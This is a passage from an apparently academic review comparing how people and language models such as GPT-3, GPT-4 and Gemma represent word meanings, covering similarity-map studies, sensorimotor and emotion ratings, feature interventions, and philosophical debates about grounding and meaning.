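The researchers used each task to build a three-dimensional map of the items, then measured how much of the variation in distances on one map another map could reproduce. For people, the figure was 96% between feature lists and choices, 84% between feature lists and ratings, and 72% between choices and ratings, despite the differences in language, country and decade.

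GPT-3, one of the strongest models at the time, did the same tasks. This table shows how much of the variation in each human map was reproduced by GPT-3's maps.

| GPT-3's task | Human feature lists | Human choices | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing and checking features | 89% | 78% | 89% |
| Choosing the closer word | 82% | 80% | 69% |
| Rating pairs | 32% | 14% | 51% |

GPT-3's ratings also reproduced less than half of the variation in its other two maps. Suresh and colleagues conclude that people have a conceptual core that stays the same across tasks, and that a language model may not have one.

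GPT-3's incoherence comes mostly from rating pairs. Its feature lists and choices agreed with each other at 72%, which equals the lowest figure for people. Later models rate pairs far better, and GPT-4 reaches 0.86 on SimLex-999. The choice of items also makes every map look more accurate. In 225 of the 435 pairs, one item is a tool and the other an animal, so a system that can only tell tools from animals gets a large part of the structure right. Within the animals, the map from GPT-3's choices looked very different from the human one.

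Newer models still behave differently from task to task. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 models two kinds of task about abstract words such as justice and theory. In the first, models followed the instructions from an earlier study of people and named four properties or situations that a word brought to mind. The researchers sorted the answers into four types: things one can sense or do, feelings and inner states, social matters, and purely verbal associations. For each type, they correlated its share of people's answers with its share of the model's answers across 293 words.

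The best model reached an average correlation of 0.38 with people, while two independent groups of people would reach about 0.97 with each other. In a second experiment, with 235 abstract words and other types, the corresponding figures were 0.37 and 0.92. Models offered more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people did. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and the models resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

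In the other task, models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as how strongly a word relates to emotion, colour or morality. The best model reached 0.76, against a ceiling of about 0.87, and larger models did better. The two tasks used different words and scales, so the researchers also compared the 93 words that both tasks included. Models reached 78% of the human ceiling when they rated these words and 32% when they described them freely.

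A language model sorted the free answers into types, which could have skewed the result. But when two authors sorted some of the answers by hand, the average correlation changed by only 0.014, although they agreed with each other on just 69% of the answers. The gap between the tasks is far too large for the sorting to explain.

A model can give nearly human answers when the question names the relevant dimension, yet rely on different information when nothing prompts it. This matters for SimLex-999 because it is a rating task whose instructions explain that dimension at length. People's answers also depend on wording. The students in Simmons and Estes's study gave more thematic answers when the question used "like" instead of "similar to", but that shift was much smaller than the one Chlapanis and colleagues found.

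### Senses, movement and feelings

A model trained only on text has no bodily experience, so it should do worst on the features of concepts that depend most on the body. Xu, Peng and colleagues found this pattern in a study of 4,442 words. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) note in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* that GPT-4 and Gemini, whose training included images, did better than the text-only GPT-3.5 and PaLM on properties linked to vision, such as how easily a word calls up a mental picture. They take this as a sign that visual input enriches concepts beyond what language provides. The comparison is suggestive at best, because GPT-4 also improved on GPT-3.5 in many other ways.

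*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (Hong, Shao and Feng, 2026) also covers social and emotional features. Twenty Mandarin speakers and five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated 766 Mandarin nouns and verbs on ten dimensions, including motion, space, emotion, socialness and animacy (how alive something is). The researchers then applied RSA to tables of similarities between the ten dimensions, rather than between the words. Two dimensions count as similar if the same words score high on both, so each table has only 45 different entries. The study therefore shows whether a model relates, say, animacy to socialness as people do, but not whether it represents the same words as similar.

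The more capable models produced tables closer to the human one, but agreement with the human ratings on emotion and animacy did not rise reliably with model size. Animacy stood apart from the other dimensions in the models' tables, while space stood apart in the human table.

The words came from eight stories that one speaker had told in a brain scanner. Twenty-two listeners later heard the recordings, also in a scanner. Hong and colleagues used the ratings to predict the part of the listeners' brain activity that followed the speaker's. Overall, the ratings from all five models predicted it about as well as the human ratings. But the patterns across brain regions and dimensions differed, and a classifier given both the spatial and the temporal patterns could distinguish the human ratings from those of every model. The human and model ratings thus had nearly equal overall scores but different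 structures, as the 0.20 bound allows.

The brain results differed most for emotion, which Hong and colleagues attribute to the models' lack of bodily and social experience. But the emotion ratings from all five models also predicted some brain activity that the human ratings did not. The human ratings, averaged over 20 people who rated words without context, may have been an incomplete record of how the listeners felt about the stories. An earlier study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), had listed emotion among the domains that a model can learn from language alone.

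Researchers can also supply some of the missing information. *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026) describes further training on the Lancaster norms, in which people rated 39,710 English words from 0 to 5 for six senses and five parts of the body. According to *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, this kind of training substantially improves a model's own ratings and may reorganise how it arranges meanings. If so, a model can acquire a human-like similarity structure for smells from a table of numbers, but that structure alone doesn't show whether the model has human-like concepts of smells.

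### Changing a representation and watching the answers

Nearly all of this evidence is correlational. To show that an arrangement of vectors guides a model's judgements, one would have to change the vectors and see the judgements change.

Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the dominant dimensions from GPT-2 and XLNet and found that these dimensions affected the cosines far more than the models' predictions. This is a discouraging precedent for using a correlation between cosines and human ratings as evidence of shared concepts.

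Chlapanis and colleagues intervened on Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's hidden states down into thousands of features, many of which respond to one recognisable kind of content. For most of the human rating scales, they found a feature whose strength correlated with the ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. They then held such a feature at a high value while the model listed properties of abstract words. Holding the social feature high made social properties 14.7% more frequent, and holding the inner-state feature high made feelings 9.4% more frequent.

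The features therefore have some influence on what the model writes. The researchers treat this as a check that they had labelled the features correctly, and they note that some features also respond to unrelated words. Artificially increasing a feature's activation also does not show how much the model uses that feature without intervention. The researchers measured generated properties, not judgements of similarity. For similarity, Schiekiera and colleagues suggest altering or removing particular activations and checking whether the model's choices of related words shift as predicted.

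Xu and colleagues have indirect evidence that the structure matters. Among the open models they compared, those whose similarity tables were closest to LLaMA3-70B's also did best on a range of tests of language understanding and reasoning (ρ = 0.831). They take this to mean that a good conceptual structure supports good performance. But larger models with more training data tend to do better on both measures, so size and training data could produce the correlation on their own.

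### Meaning without reference

Even if a model's similarity table matched the human one perfectly and for the same reasons, some philosophers would still deny that the model's words mean what ours do. Fodor and Lepore give the example of two people who think about dogs. One places dogs low on a scale of size and in the middle of a scale of speed. The other places them low on a scale of usefulness and in the middle of a scale of furriness. Dogs have the same position on both pairs of scales, but the two people think quite different things about them.

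This objection assumes that a concept's content depends on its connection to things in the world. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reject that assumption in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They defend conceptual role theory, which holds that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. The theory easily explains why "unicorn" has a meaning even though there are no unicorns. It also implies that we can't settle whether a model's words have meaning by pointing out that it learned from text, and that we have to examine how its internal states relate to one another.

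On conceptual role theory, similarity structure is relevant evidence about concepts. But a similarity rating for "student" and "pupil" captures very little of the role of "pupil", which includes the facts that a pupil has a teacher, usually attends a school and may become a graduate. Two pairs of words can also have the same similarity rating but be related in completely different ways, as smart–dumb and dirty–narrow are. Supporters of the theory therefore need tests of inference as well as tests of similarity.

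In *Word meaning in minds and machines*, Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy grant that language models predict people's judgements of word similarity fairly well. But they argue that a theory of word meaning must also explain how people use words to describe what they see, express what they want, follow requests, make sense of new combinations of words and change their beliefs. They also argue that models tie words too closely to patterns in text.

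They wrote before chatbots were widely used, and some of the complaint is out of date. Current models follow instructions, describe photographs and make sense of phrases nobody has written before. But their point about similarity still stands. They already accept that models do well on similarity, so a SimLex-999 score of 0.99 would give them no reason to change their minds.

*Language writ large* takes a similar position, holding that language models completely lack sensorimotor grounding, the ability to connect words to the things they stand for. It suggests that some of the apparent depth of their answers comes from regularities in language that appear only at a very large scale. If so, people and models could agree on SimLex-999 because both have learned from language, even if the models lack what people learned in other ways.

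*Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that a lack of grounding does not automatically disqualify a model as an account of the mind, because researchers still disagree about how much grounding matters to people. It proposes to make the dispute empirical by looking for measurable differences where grounding ought to matter most. If there are none, it argues, there is little reason to insist on grounding.

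By that standard, the weakness on sensory and motor features counts against text-only models. The gap that Chlapanis and colleagues found for abstract words is less clear evidence against them, because at least part of it must come from something other than missing grounding. The study also tested versions of the models from before the final stages of training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. These versions were moderately closer to people than the finished models were, even though they had learned from text alone and had no more contact with the world.
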